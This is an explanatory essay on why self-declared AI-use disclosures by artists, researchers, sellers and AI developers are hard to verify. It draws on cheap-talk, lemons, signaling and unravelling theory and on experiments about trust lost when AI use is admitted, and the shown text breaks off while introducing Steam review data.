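# Self-declared AI disclosures that cannot be verified: when voluntary honesty survives

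## Which claims about AI can outsiders not check?

An AI disclosure is a statement by a person or company about whether and how they used AI, or about how they built and tested an AI system. Researchers include disclosures in their papers, sellers in shop listings, and game studios when they enter awards, while AI companies publish them alongside new models. Some disclosures are voluntary, but platforms, journals and, more recently, governments require others.

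Most disclosures rest on the speaker's word. The buyer of a drawing can't see how it was made, and the user of a chatbot can't see the tests that the company ran before release. Economists have long studied such claims, for example in work on cheap talk (claims that take no money or effort to make, that nobody can check and that carry no penalty if false) and on lemons markets, where buyers can't tell good products from bad, so they pay an average price and sellers of good products leave. How far this theory applies to AI depends on exactly what the speaker claims and what other people can see.

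A freelance illustrator might sell portraits online under the label "made without AI", spending about two days on each and charging accordingly. A competitor can generate a similar picture in minutes and give it the same label. Customers want a picture drawn by a person and would pay less for a generated one, but they can't tell for certain from the image file which they have bought.

### Four kinds of claim

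| Claim | Typical speaker | What an outsider can observe | Who gains from a false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No AI was used" | Artist, writer, game studio | The finished work | A maker who used AI and hides it |
| "AI was used for this part" | Researcher, student, designer | The finished work and the admitted uses | A maker who used more AI than the statement admits |
| "Our product runs on AI" | Company addressing customers or investors | What the product does | A company with little AI, which exaggerates it |
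| "We tested this model for these dangers" | AI developer | The published results and the behaviour of the released model | A developer that tested too little, or disliked the results |

People making the first two claims are tempted to understate their use of AI, because many buyers value work less when they learn that AI helped make it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) cites auction evidence from Mandel and Imas that people value artwork less when they believe AI was involved, and that even minimal involvement causes a disproportionately large drop. If the illustrator's customers behave the same way, she would have a reason to hide even one AI-generated background.

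Awards create a similar motive. When the studio Sandfall Interactive submitted its game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* to the 2025 Indie Game Awards, its representatives agreed that the developers had used no generative AI, according to the organisers' statement in GamesBeat. On the day of the awards premiere, the studio confirmed that it had used AI art in production. The organisers cited this confirmation when they withdrew both of the game's prizes, Game of the Year and Debut Game (Malay Mail, 2025).

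Research papers now commonly state which parts of the work used AI. In a typical example, *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026), a paper on hidden signals in AI-written text, reports that AI tools generated test prompts, wrote some of the code and drafted parts of the manuscript, but played no part in the mathematical claims or proofs. A reader can check whether the proofs are correct, but has only the authors' statement about who or what wrote them. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) is even more specific, crediting Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code with suggesting particular figures for one section. Such detailed statements are probably candid, but a reader cannot tell from a list of admitted uses, however long, whether it is complete.

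Companies that say their product runs on AI are usually tempted to exaggerate its role rather than hide it. This practice, known as AI washing, benefits a company when customers or investors pay extra for AI. Outsiders can see what the product does, but hand-written rules or human staff could be doing much of the work. The temptation can also change with the audience, so a publisher might boast about its AI to shareholders and play it down to readers.

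Developers usually report safety testing in a model card, a document published with an AI model that states its uses, tests and limits. Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, so they can check more than the illustrator's customers can. But they cannot see how hard the developer tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, or whether it left out a test that went badly, so the developer could claim to have been more careful than it was.

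For both kinds of company claim, the company holds most of the records. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), an opponent in court cannot substantiate a request for those records without supporting information, and the company does not have to open its files until the request is substantiated.

### Lies, silence and vague statements

The magazine Entrepreneur describes a buyer on Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts and original designs, who complained after buying a picture described as handmade and later concluding that AI had produced it. The seller refused a return, citing a no-refund policy. If the buyer was right and the seller knew it, the description was a lie.

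Silence is harder to interpret, because a seller who never mentions AI has said nothing false, and a missing label is weak evidence that AI played no part. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Only 61% of their test uploads carrying standard technical markers of AI origin received a label, and only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in the sample had one from the platform.

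Evidence is mixed on whether people trust content more when it has no label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that people often treat content without a warning as verified. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites a study by Sietsema and colleagues in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility. Liu, writing in a London School of Economics student newspaper, describes illustrators whose critics even took silence after an accusation as an admission of guilt.

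Vague statements can mislead an audience even when they are true, or at least not clearly false. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art*, from December 2026, describes customers who generate an image and then pay an artist to remake it. The label "made by hand" is true of the resulting picture, even though its design came from a machine. Liu mentions artists who trace AI images or colour in AI drafts.

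Some vagueness is innocent, because people disagree about what counts as using AI. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, gives a scale that runs from fixing a typo through correcting grammar, shortening a sentence, reorganising paragraphs and suggesting an argument to generating a whole section. Few people would want a typo fix declared and most would object to a generated section, but there is no agreed line between them. One creator whom LeeYouk interviewed had used an AI fill tool to adapt magazine images to a layout without disclosing it. The creator considered the edits minor and thought a label might have led viewers to assume that AI had made the entire post and scroll past.

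Suppose the illustrator had generated a composition with AI and painted over it. "Made without AI" would be a lie, and "painted by hand" would be true but misleading. A complete recording of her work would disprove only the first statement, which is one reason better evidence alone does not make disclosures informative.

### AI claims as credence goods

Economists classify goods partly by when the buyer can judge them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality they learn through use. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of the first and wine of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. Repairs are the usual example, because a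 driver whose car works again may never learn whether the mechanic replaced a part or only charged for it.

One product can have qualities of all three kinds. Customers can judge the look of the illustrator's portrait before they buy it, and they learn over the years whether the print fades. The absence of AI is a credence quality, and McGurk and Khachaturov say the same of human authorship generally, since buyers cannot reliably tell from the output alone whether a person or a system produced it. A chatbot's usefulness is an experience quality, while the thoroughness of its safety testing is mostly a credence quality, although a serious accident might reveal something about it. Customers of a product that "runs on AI" learn whether it works but rarely learn whether AI is what makes it work.

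Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, separate three ways in which an expert can cheat a customer:

- undertreatment, where the customer gets less than the problem needed
- overtreatment, where the customer gets an expensive service that a cheap one could have replaced
- overcharging, where the customer gets a cheap service and pays for an expensive one.

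Selling a generated portrait at the price of a drawn one most closely resembles overcharging. Customers traditionally protect themselves by making the service visible, for instance by asking a mechanic to leave the old part in the trunk. Another protection is liability, which makes the mechanic answer for a repair that fails. Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that every earlier model of credence goods had assumed one of these two protections.

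The illustrator's customers can rely on neither. They cannot watch the work, and a generated portrait does not break down in a way that would expose the seller. In this respect, an AI-use claim is a harder case than car repair, the theory's original example.

Being unable to check a disclosure is a problem only for people who care about the process. Turner reports that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* does not require AI disclosures. Its editor, Harlan Krumholz, holds authors responsible for what they publish, and Turner agrees, because a disclosure does not help a journal check whether the results support the conclusions. AI used to conduct the research still belongs in the methods section. This approach works for a paper whose evidence a reviewer can examine, but it does not help customers who are paying for a person to spend two days drawing.

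### Why non-use is so hard to prove

One good piece of evidence, such as a saved prompt, a chat log or an image straight out of the generator, can show that somebody used AI. To show that nobody used it, the maker has to account for every tool and source used throughout the process. The illustrator can show her sketches and layered files, but these cannot rule out that she took the composition from a generator on another device.

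An artist may not know whether her own work contains AI-made material. In late 2025 some players accused Sean Dove, a freelance artist for the game *Fortnite*, of using AI for an in-game image. According to Push Square's *Fortnite Artist Fights Back Against Generative AI Accusations from Fans* (2025), he revealed the layers of his file one by one and persuaded the outlet that he had made the piece by hand. He also said that he had taken the background clocks from Google Images and might have picked up an AI-made one without noticing. The layers were good evidence that he had made the piece by hand, but they could not show that it contained no AI-made material.

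Large companies have the same trouble. Square Enix, the Japanese game publisher, denied that its team had used generative tools for the cover of a *Kingdom Hearts* collection and blamed human error for the picture's mistakes, such as Donald Duck's uneven number of fingers. Creative Bloq's *The Square Enix AI fiasco* notes that nobody outside the studio can tell whether the denial is true, and that people remained suspicious after three revised versions of the cover. The article advises artists to keep drafts, version histories and screen recordings.

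Some Chinese art communities go further and ask the accused to draw in public. In the procedure Liu describes, the accuser and the artist agree on a wager through a go-between, the artist draws live on a subject the accuser picks, and other artists and customers vote on the result. The wager discourages careless accusations because it gives accusers something to lose. But a live drawing demonstrates skill, and a skilled artist could still have used AI for the disputed picture. Liu also points out that work done under such pressure may not represent the artist's other pieces.

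Technical records help outsiders check a disclosure but cannot fully verify it. A signed provenance record attaches a tamper-evident history to a file, but *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that a valid signature does not establish that the history is true or complete. Detection software examines the finished work, and by 2026 the strongest models were good at telling human from AI authors, as the title of *Frontier models need only one text* indicates. But readers can learn little from a text's style about how it was produced. *Humanly* (2026), which presents a writing environment that logs how a document is written, gives the example of an AI draft that a person then polished. Readers cannot tell from the final text that the AI draft came first. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) treats disclosures, provenance records and traces of the work as evidence of different strengths. Under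 that approach, the illustrator's layers make her claim more believable but do not prove it.

The asymmetry is different for company claims. A company that runs its product on AI can let an auditor inspect the system, and a developer that ran a safety test can produce the logs. Negative claims are harder for them to prove, such as that no human staff step in behind the scenes or that no other test gave a worse result.

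### Voluntary and required disclosures

The illustrator's label is voluntary, but many AI disclosures are mandatory. Etsy's *Creativity Standards* require sellers to state in the listing description if they created an item with AI. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* require contributors to tick a box for images made with AI. Under its *New Generative AI policy* (2026), the arts journal *Artivate* has asked every author for a yes-or-no answer about AI use since June 2026.

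Governments have also added duties, mostly for AI providers and platforms. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) lists labelling rules in force in China since September 2025, in South Korea since January 2026, in India since February 2026 and in California since 2 August 2026. The European Union's transparency duties began to apply on the same day as California's, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

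A disclosure requirement takes away the option of staying silent. On the games marketplace itch.io, people who sell game assets must say whether a project contains generative AI, and 80 Level reports that a "no" automatically adds a public "No AI" tag. A seller who used AI must therefore admit it, lie or leave. A false answer also breaks a rule, and platforms such as Adobe can remove content or close an account for violations.

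Those penalties matter only if somebody finds out. Turner, who requires AI disclosures from his own students, thinks enforcement is impossible because people who follow the rules have to explain themselves, while "someone willing to be dishonest can leave the box unchecked". Wu and colleagues formally model the same choice on a platform that requires disclosure. Creators who label their work face a credibility discount, *f*, from viewers. Creators who conceal AI use risk a penalty, *p*, and a further loss of trust, *k*, but only if the platform's detector, with accuracy *β*, catches them. If *β* is zero, *p* and *k* never apply, but everybody who labels honestly still faces *f*. A creator on a platform with no disclosure rule faces the same calculation, apart from any personal reluctance to break rules.

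Legal duties can also depend on facts that outsiders cannot check. According to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, the EU rules require disclosure of AI-generated text on matters of public interest only if it has not been through human review or editorial control. Readers cannot see whether an editor reviewed an article. South Korean law provides for fines of roughly $20,000 per violation, but Smashing Magazine notes a one-year grace period before enforcement, during which the duty applies without the fine. If the illustrator's marketplace required sellers to answer a question about AI but never checked their answers, her truthful "no" and her competitor's false one would produce the same tag.

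## What does theory predict when a claim is free and cannot be checked?

If the illustrator's portrait and her competitor's carry the same tag, buyers have no reason to pay more for hers. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed the same problem in the used-car market, where sellers know more about their cars than buyers do. He found that bad cars can push good ones out of the market. Later economists worked out when unverified claims, costly signals or proof can prevent this.

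### How honest sellers leave

Suppose that a portrait drawn by a person costs 6 to make and is worth 10 to buyers, while a generated one costs 1 and is worth 4. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell. Each drawn portrait would create a gain of 4 for buyer and seller to share, and each generated one a gain of 3. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay only what the average portrait is worth. If *q* is the share of portraits that people drew, that average is

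10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 6*q*

When *q* is one half, the price is 7, so the illustrator earns 1 per portrait and her competitor earns 6. Profits like his attract more sellers who use AI, and *q* falls as they arrive. At one third, the price is 6, which only just covers the illustrator's costs. Below one third, she would lose money on every sale, so she and the others who draw stop selling, and the price drops to 4. Buyers can no longer get a drawn portrait, although they value one at 10 and the illustrator would sell for anything above 6.

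Akerlof's own example has a worse outcome, in which no cars are sold. He assumed that the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p*, owners offer only cars worth less than *p* to them. The average quality on sale is therefore *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*. Buyers would overpay at every price, so they buy nothing, even though every car is worth more to them than to its owner. Trade continues in the portrait market because generated portraits are still worth making at a price of 4.

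Akerlof argued that dishonesty does harm by driving out honest business as well as by taking money from cheated customers. In the portrait market, customers stop overpaying once the illustrators have left, because they then pay 4 for portraits worth 4. The remaining harm is that nobody makes drawn portraits for sale, and a count of complaints or refunds would not show it.

A free label does not help buyers tell drawn portraits from generated ones. Suppose sellers can write "human-made" on a portrait at no cost, and buyers at first believe it, paying 10 with the label and 4 without. A seller of generated portraits earns 9 with the label and 3 without, so he adds it. Once every seller does, the share of drawn portraits among the labelled ones is *q*, as in the whole market, and the price returns to 4 + 6*q*. Economists call this a pooling outcome, because sellers of different types all make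 the same claim. The label now gives buyers no information, but the illustrator still has to use it, because buyers would assume an unlabelled portrait was generated and pay 4.

Akerlof described several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A brand reassures customers partly because they can stop buying from a seller who disappoints them. Brands and money-back guarantees give portrait buyers little protection, because buyers rarely find out about hidden AI use.

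### When free claims carry some information

The free label failed because every seller wanted buyers to believe the same thing, whatever the truth. The interests of speakers and listeners often conflict less than this. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender, a receiver who acts on the sender's message, and varying degrees of conflict between their interests. An equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. In every equilibrium of this model, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

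A standard example shows why rough statements can survive when exact ones cannot. Suppose a person wrote some share of a text, anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and AI wrote the rest. An editor wants to know the share to decide how closely to check the text. The writer wants the editor to believe the share is 0.1 higher than it is. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the gap between the editor's estimate and the estimate they would like.

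If the editor believed exact figures, the writer would add 0.1 to the true human share, so the editor could not trust them. But the writer can honestly choose between two rough statements, "mostly AI" for human shares below 0.3 and "mostly human" for shares above it. The editor then estimates the share as the middle of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "mostly AI" and 0.65 for "mostly human". A writer whose true share is exactly 0.3 would like the editor to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so this writer has no preference between the statements. Writers with lower shares do better with "mostly AI" and writers with higher shares do better with "mostly human", so no writer gains by lying.

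If *b* is the amount by which the writer wants to inflate the share, the dividing line is at ½ − 2*b*. More generally, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When *b* is 0.02, the writer can use up to five ranges. When *b* is 0.25 or more, even two ranges are impossible, so the editor learns nothing.

These models always allow an outcome called babbling, in which the editor learns nothing, even when the writer's and editor's interests match perfectly. The writer's words have no connection with the truth, so the editor ignores them, which leaves the writer no reason to choose them carefully. But Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the facts, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges. A journal and its authors could therefore both gain from an agreed set of categories, provided the authors are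 only mildly tempted to exaggerate. In this model, broad categories such as "AI-assisted" may be the most precise claims that authors have reason to make honestly, even though they can look evasive.

The illustrator's competitor, by contrast, wants the highest possible price however he made the portrait, so he will use any phrase that raises it. Unless lying would trouble his conscience or hurt his reputation, babbling is the only equilibrium. The theory therefore predicts more honesty from a researcher whose readers mainly want to know which passages to check than from a seller whose customers pay extra for work made without AI.

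### When a label costs more to fake

Employers can't see how productive job applicants are and have little reason to believe what applicants say about themselves. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that education can reveal productivity even if it teaches nothing useful. This works only if getting an education is less of a burden for productive people, counting money, time and effort together.

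In his example, workers in one group produce 1 and workers in the other produce 2. A level of education *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches some level *y*\* and 1 to everybody else. Reaching *y*\* raises a worker's wage by 1, so the less productive workers won't do it if *y*\* is above 1, and the more productive workers will if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore produces a separating outcome, in which the two types choose differently and employers can tell them apart. Education is then a costly signal, an action that conveys information because it costs honest people less than those who would fake it.

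McGurk and Khachaturov apply this reasoning to human-made goods in an appendix to their 2026 paper. The human premium π is the extra that buyers pay for work they believe was made without AI. An honest maker pays *c*<sub>H</sub> to document the work, for instance through provenance records or certification. A seller of AI-made goods who falsely claims human origin bears a cost *c*<sub>A</sub>, which includes legal liability and the risk to the seller's reputation. The label separates the two when

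*c*<sub>A</sub> > π > *c*<sub>H</sub>

In the portrait market, the premium is 10 − 4 = 6. The table shows what each seller would earn at different label costs if buyers believed the label. A seller earns 3 from a generated portrait without a label in every case.

| Cost of label to illustrator | Cost of label to faker | Illustrator earns with label | Faker earns with label | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
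| 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | AI sellers use the label too |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | 4 | AI sellers use the label and illustrators leave |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | Only illustrators use the label |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Some AI sellers use the label |

A fee of 5 for everybody is worse than a free label, because the illustrator has higher production costs and cannot afford it, while her competitor can. A certification scheme that charges all applicants but doesn't examine their work would have this effect. The label becomes informative only when faking it costs more than the premium and using it honestly costs less than the premium, for example when faking costs 7 and honest use costs 1.

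The illustrator's two days of drawing are also a lot of work, but they count as a signal only if something connects them to the label.

When the cost of faking drops from 7 to 5, the label loses only part of its value. AI sellers start to use it, which lowers the average worth of labelled portraits and therefore their price. If there are plenty of such sellers, this continues until the labelled price reaches 9, where a faker earns 9 − 1 − 5 = 3, the same as without the label. Five sixths of the labelled portraits are then drawn by people, and the premium has shrunk to 5, the cost of faking. The illustrator needs a labelled price of at least 7 to cover her costs of 6 for the portrait and 1 for the label, so she leaves once the cost of faking falls below 3.

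Even a label that works perfectly can leave honest makers worse off. With costs of 1 and 7, the illustrator earns 3 on each portrait. In an unlabelled market where people drew nine tenths of the portraits, the price would be 9.4 and she would earn 3.4. She benefits from the label only if people would draw less than five sixths of the portraits in the unlabelled market. Spence similarly found that a higher education requirement costs productive workers more without giving employers new information. Honest makers may therefore see little point in certification while fakes are rare.

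McGurk and Khachaturov expect lying about the label to become more attractive as AI output spreads, because the premium should rise as human work becomes scarcer and the cost of faking should fall as imitation improves. They conclude that verification has to keep pace with imitation. They also suggest that logic partly guarantees the condition, because an AI-made product cannot carry a human-made label without contradicting it. But the seller loses nothing from the contradiction unless somebody discovers it.

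### Why silence reveals so much when sellers have proof

Economists have mostly studied communication under one of two assumptions, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Speakers can say anything in models of cheap talk, while in models of verifiable disclosure, which began with papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. The second assumption leads to an optimistic result known as unravelling, which *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews in detail.

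Take five portraits whose makers drew all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the picture by hand. Buyers who knew these shares would value the portraits at 10, 8.5, 7, 5.5 and 4. Each maker can either prove their share for free or say nothing.

1. If everybody is silent, buyers pay the average of 7. The maker of the fully drawn portrait shows her proof and gets 10.
2. The average value of the other four is 6.25, so the second maker shows proof and gets 8.5.
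3. The average of the remaining three is 5.5, so the third maker shows proof and gets 7.
4. The last two would sell for 4.75 each, so the fourth maker shows proof and gets 5.5.
5. Only the fully generated portrait is left. Buyers now know what silence means and pay 4.

No law requires these makers to disclose their share, but all except the last have something to gain by doing so. Dranove and Jin note that government disclosure rules are unnecessary under this theory. But the first step works only if makers can prove their share. If they could only state it, the maker of the generated portrait would also say "all of it", and buyers would have no reason to pay the first maker 10.

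With AI use, the people who have proof are mostly not the people who would gain from showing it. A seller of generated portraits can show his prompts, but doing so lowers his price from 4 + 6*q* to 4. When *q* is one half, that costs him 3 per portrait. The illustrator would gain from proving that she used no AI, but her sketches and files cannot rule it out. Neither offers proof, so buyers cannot treat its absence as a sign of AI use. A silent seller therefore gets the average price, and the process never starts.

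Claims by companies should unravel more easily, because a company whose product really runs on AI can prove it and has a motive to do so. If competitors accept audits and one company refuses, investors have good reason to be suspicious. Users can also draw conclusions when an AI developer refuses to show the results of a particular safety test, but they can learn little from silence about tests they have never heard of.

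### Why unravelling stops short even with proof

Sellers who have proof do not always show it. Dranove and Jin observe that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones say nothing, and that restaurants usually did not publish their hygiene reports until regulators made them. They list several conditions for full unravelling, including that disclosure is free, sellers know their own quality, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Experiments suggest that the last condition often fails.

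In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, as in an earlier one by Boyan Jovanovic, disclosure is costly. If each of the five makers has to pay 2 to show proof, the first nets 8 and the second nets 6.5, and both do better than by staying silent. The third would net only 5, which is less than the 5.5 average value of the three remaining portraits, so the third stays silent and disclosure stops there. The undisclosed portraits now include a half-drawn one as well as a generated one, so buyers can't assume that a silent maker's portrait was generated.

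Ronald Dye's 1985 model is closer to the illustrator's situation. In it, some sellers have no information to disclose and cannot prove this, so sellers with bad news can pretend to be among them. Similarly, a seller of generated portraits can pass for an illustrator who kept no records.

Suppose people drew half of all portraits, and half of these illustrators have recordings that buyers accept as proof. They show the recordings and sell their portraits for 10. People drew one third of the remaining portraits, so the price without proof is 6, which just covers the costs of illustrators without recordings. If 60% of illustrators had recordings, the price without proof would fall to about 5.7, and the other 40% would have to leave the market. Giving more honest illustrators a way to prove their work can therefore drive out others who are equally honest.

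*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines these models into one. Each seller has a private cost of disclosure, which buyers can only estimate. If the cost is the same for every seller, the model becomes Verrecchia's. If it is either zero or infinite, the model becomes Dye's, because a seller with nothing to show is equivalent to one with an infinite cost. Akerlof's market also fits, since an owner who keeps a good car and gives up the cash from a sale resembles a seller who pays to disclose, and an owner who accepts the average price resembles one who stays silent.

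If a seller's true value is *x* and the cost of disclosure is *c*, the price of silence *P* has to satisfy

*P* = E[*x* | *x* < *P* + *c*]

Buyers pay silent sellers the average value of those who prefer silence at that price. In the example with a cost of 2, *P* is 5.5. Sellers worth less than 7.5 stay silent, and their average value is 5.5.

Bertomeu and colleagues use the combined model to show that, contrary to a common belief, every seller may disclose even when disclosure is costly. This full unravelling can happen, for example, when very bad outcomes are common enough that silence would drastically lower a seller's price. They also fitted the model to company managers' earnings forecasts. Many of these forecasts contained bad news, which the classical models would rule out, and the estimates suggested that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. Buyers should therefore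 be careful about treating silence as a sign of bad news, because a silent seller may have found disclosure too costly.

But in their main model, whatever sellers disclose can be verified. They also sketch a case where sellers who can't afford verification publicly spend as much as their asset is worth. Buyers can believe such a seller's unverified message, because spending that much leaves nothing to gain from sending it. In theory this spending can replace proof, but an illustrator who had to give up the whole value of her portrait to be believed would have no financial reason to draw it.

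Compulsory disclosure does not always solve the problem. Dranove and Jin describe models in which sellers who must reveal everything they learn choose to learn less. A drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. An AI developer that must publish every safety result could have the same reason to run fewer tests, and outsiders would find it hard to notice the tests it skipped.

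### What happened when job applications became cheap to write

Before chatbots, an application tailored to a particular job was evidence that the applicant had read the posting and thought about the work. Now a chatbot can write one with little effort from the applicant. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how this changed the signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short written proposal and a price. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

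The researchers used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the posting, on a scale from 0 to 18. The score gave extra weight to signs that the applicant had read and understood the job, and it gave no points for tailoring in text that the worker had copied from another application. The researchers also measured the time between opening a posting and applying. The average before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was only about a minute and a half, but people who took longer wrote better-tailored proposals. Hired applicants who had made more effort were also more likely to complete the job successfully.

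Employers valued this information. Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. In the final months of the sample, from late March 2024, the same increase was equivalent to a price cut of only about $15, although the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5. The site had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and employers could not see who used it. Among proposals written with the tool, higher scores were associated with less time spent, and in the later period scores no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

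This is close to what Spence's theory predicts when a signal becomes easy for everybody to send. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, since AI may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how well freelancers did them. Galdin and Silbert therefore estimated a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

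The reason is similar to the one in Akerlof's market. Abler workers tended to have somewhat higher costs, so they lost out when applicants could compete only on price. Visible profile details, such as ratings, helped little because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. But these hiring figures come from a simulation of an extreme case. Employers in the 2024 data still paid something for a well-tailored proposal, so the real signal had weakened but still had some value.

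AI can make applications easier to write without making them less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models a sender whose pitch depends on expertise, effort, luck and a boost from AI. Pitches become harder to tell apart if AI helps novices catch up with experts, but if it helps experts much more than novices, the gap widens and readers make fewer mistakes.

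A 2023 experiment tested the model with 343 people who wrote job applications or business pitches, half of them in a field they knew and half in one they didn't. They wrote each pitch without ChatGPT and could then use it to improve the pitch. Another 801 people with relevant hiring or investing experience judged whether the writers were experts. ChatGPT raised the average rating of the pitches by about 4% but made them more alike, and screening errors rose by an estimated 4–9%. The evidence for that rise is somewhat uneven, because evaluators became measurably less certain and their errors rose when measured on a logarithmic scale, but the plain average of their squared errors hardly changed.

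The evaluators knew which pitches writers had produced with ChatGPT and took this into account. On average, they thought the writers equally likely to be experts with or without AI. But they found it harder to identify the real experts when writers used AI, and they were willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for further evidence such as a background check. So truthful disclosure of AI use does not necessarily restore the information that AI removes. Readers know to trust the text less, but they still don't know what the writer could have done alone.

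The results differed for writers from countries where English is not the main language. ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than novices' in this group, and by one of the two error measures, evaluators appeared to judge the group more accurately as a result. The other measure showed no clear difference. Contrary to the model's prediction, the group's ratings rose less than other writers'. These results modestly support the idea that AI can make a signal more informative, but they come from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current systems may differ in how much they help experts relative to novices.

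Cowgill and colleagues also describe an informal test in which the science communicator Cleo Abram and a trained artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E. The 3,000 raters thought AI improved both people's work, but improved the artist's more. If this is typical, AI could make it easier to recognise a skilled illustrator. It would not help buyers tell whether she used AI, since her best pictures might be the ones she made with it.

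Employers may respond by valuing writing more when they believe a person wrote it. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most, but made letters less informative and did not win applicants more interviews. When recruiters learned that applicants were using these tools, they valued good human-written letters more. That gives every applicant a reason to add "I wrote this myself", which takes no effort.

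## What do disclosure, silence and being caught each cost?

Whether an applicant who used a chatbot adds "I wrote this myself" depends partly on what she would lose by telling the truth. She can admit using AI, or she can keep quiet or lie and risk being caught. Researchers have studied all of these outcomes, mostly in experiments where everybody judges the same piece of work but receives different information about the use of AI. Any difference in the judgements must then come from that information.

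### What people lose by admitting AI use

The disclosure penalty is the trust, sales or ratings lost by admitting AI use. The broadest evidence for it comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments on trust in professors, supervisors, analysts, artists, investment funds and others. In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

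People might dislike it when a professor hands work to anyone else, whether a person or AI. In the grading experiment Glessmer (2025) describes, some students therefore heard that a teaching assistant had helped, some heard that AI had helped, and some heard nothing.

Trust fell even when Schilke and Reimann softened the disclosure, for example by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when participants already knew about the AI. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

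*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. Participants thought that someone who disclosed it was working in a less typical way, less committed to the job and less authentic, and these impressions accounted for the lower trust. This may explain why a good result doesn't protect the person who discloses, since the audience is judging how much of themselves that person put into the work.

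A strong reputation doesn't seem to protect people who disclose AI use either. Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent played participants a short piece of video game music. They told some that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it and others that a first-year music student had. They also told some participants that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology". *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) reports that this disclosure harmed both composers' reputations. Zimmer's name helped him only in that participants assumed he had relied on AI less than the student had. Carnevale's summary doesn't give the size of these effects.

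*Confess and Pay* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a larger project by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, in which 27,491 people in 16 experiments rated identical creative writing about 6% lower on average when they believed that AI had written it or helped to. This is well below the 16–20% losses of trust, although the scales are different. Readers who believe AI was involved may like a text almost as much and still think noticeably less of its author.

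All of these experiments measured opinions. They do not show how many people would refuse to buy something because of a disclosure.

### Half the reviews on Steam

Evidence from Steam, an online shop for computer games, is closer to actual sales. Its owner, Valve, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content on their games' pages since January 2024. In *AI in Games*, an analysis for the data company Game Oracle, Burton (2025) compared games that disclosed AI with games that did not. Only developers know their sales, so he counted each game's first-month reviews, a common industry proxy for sales.

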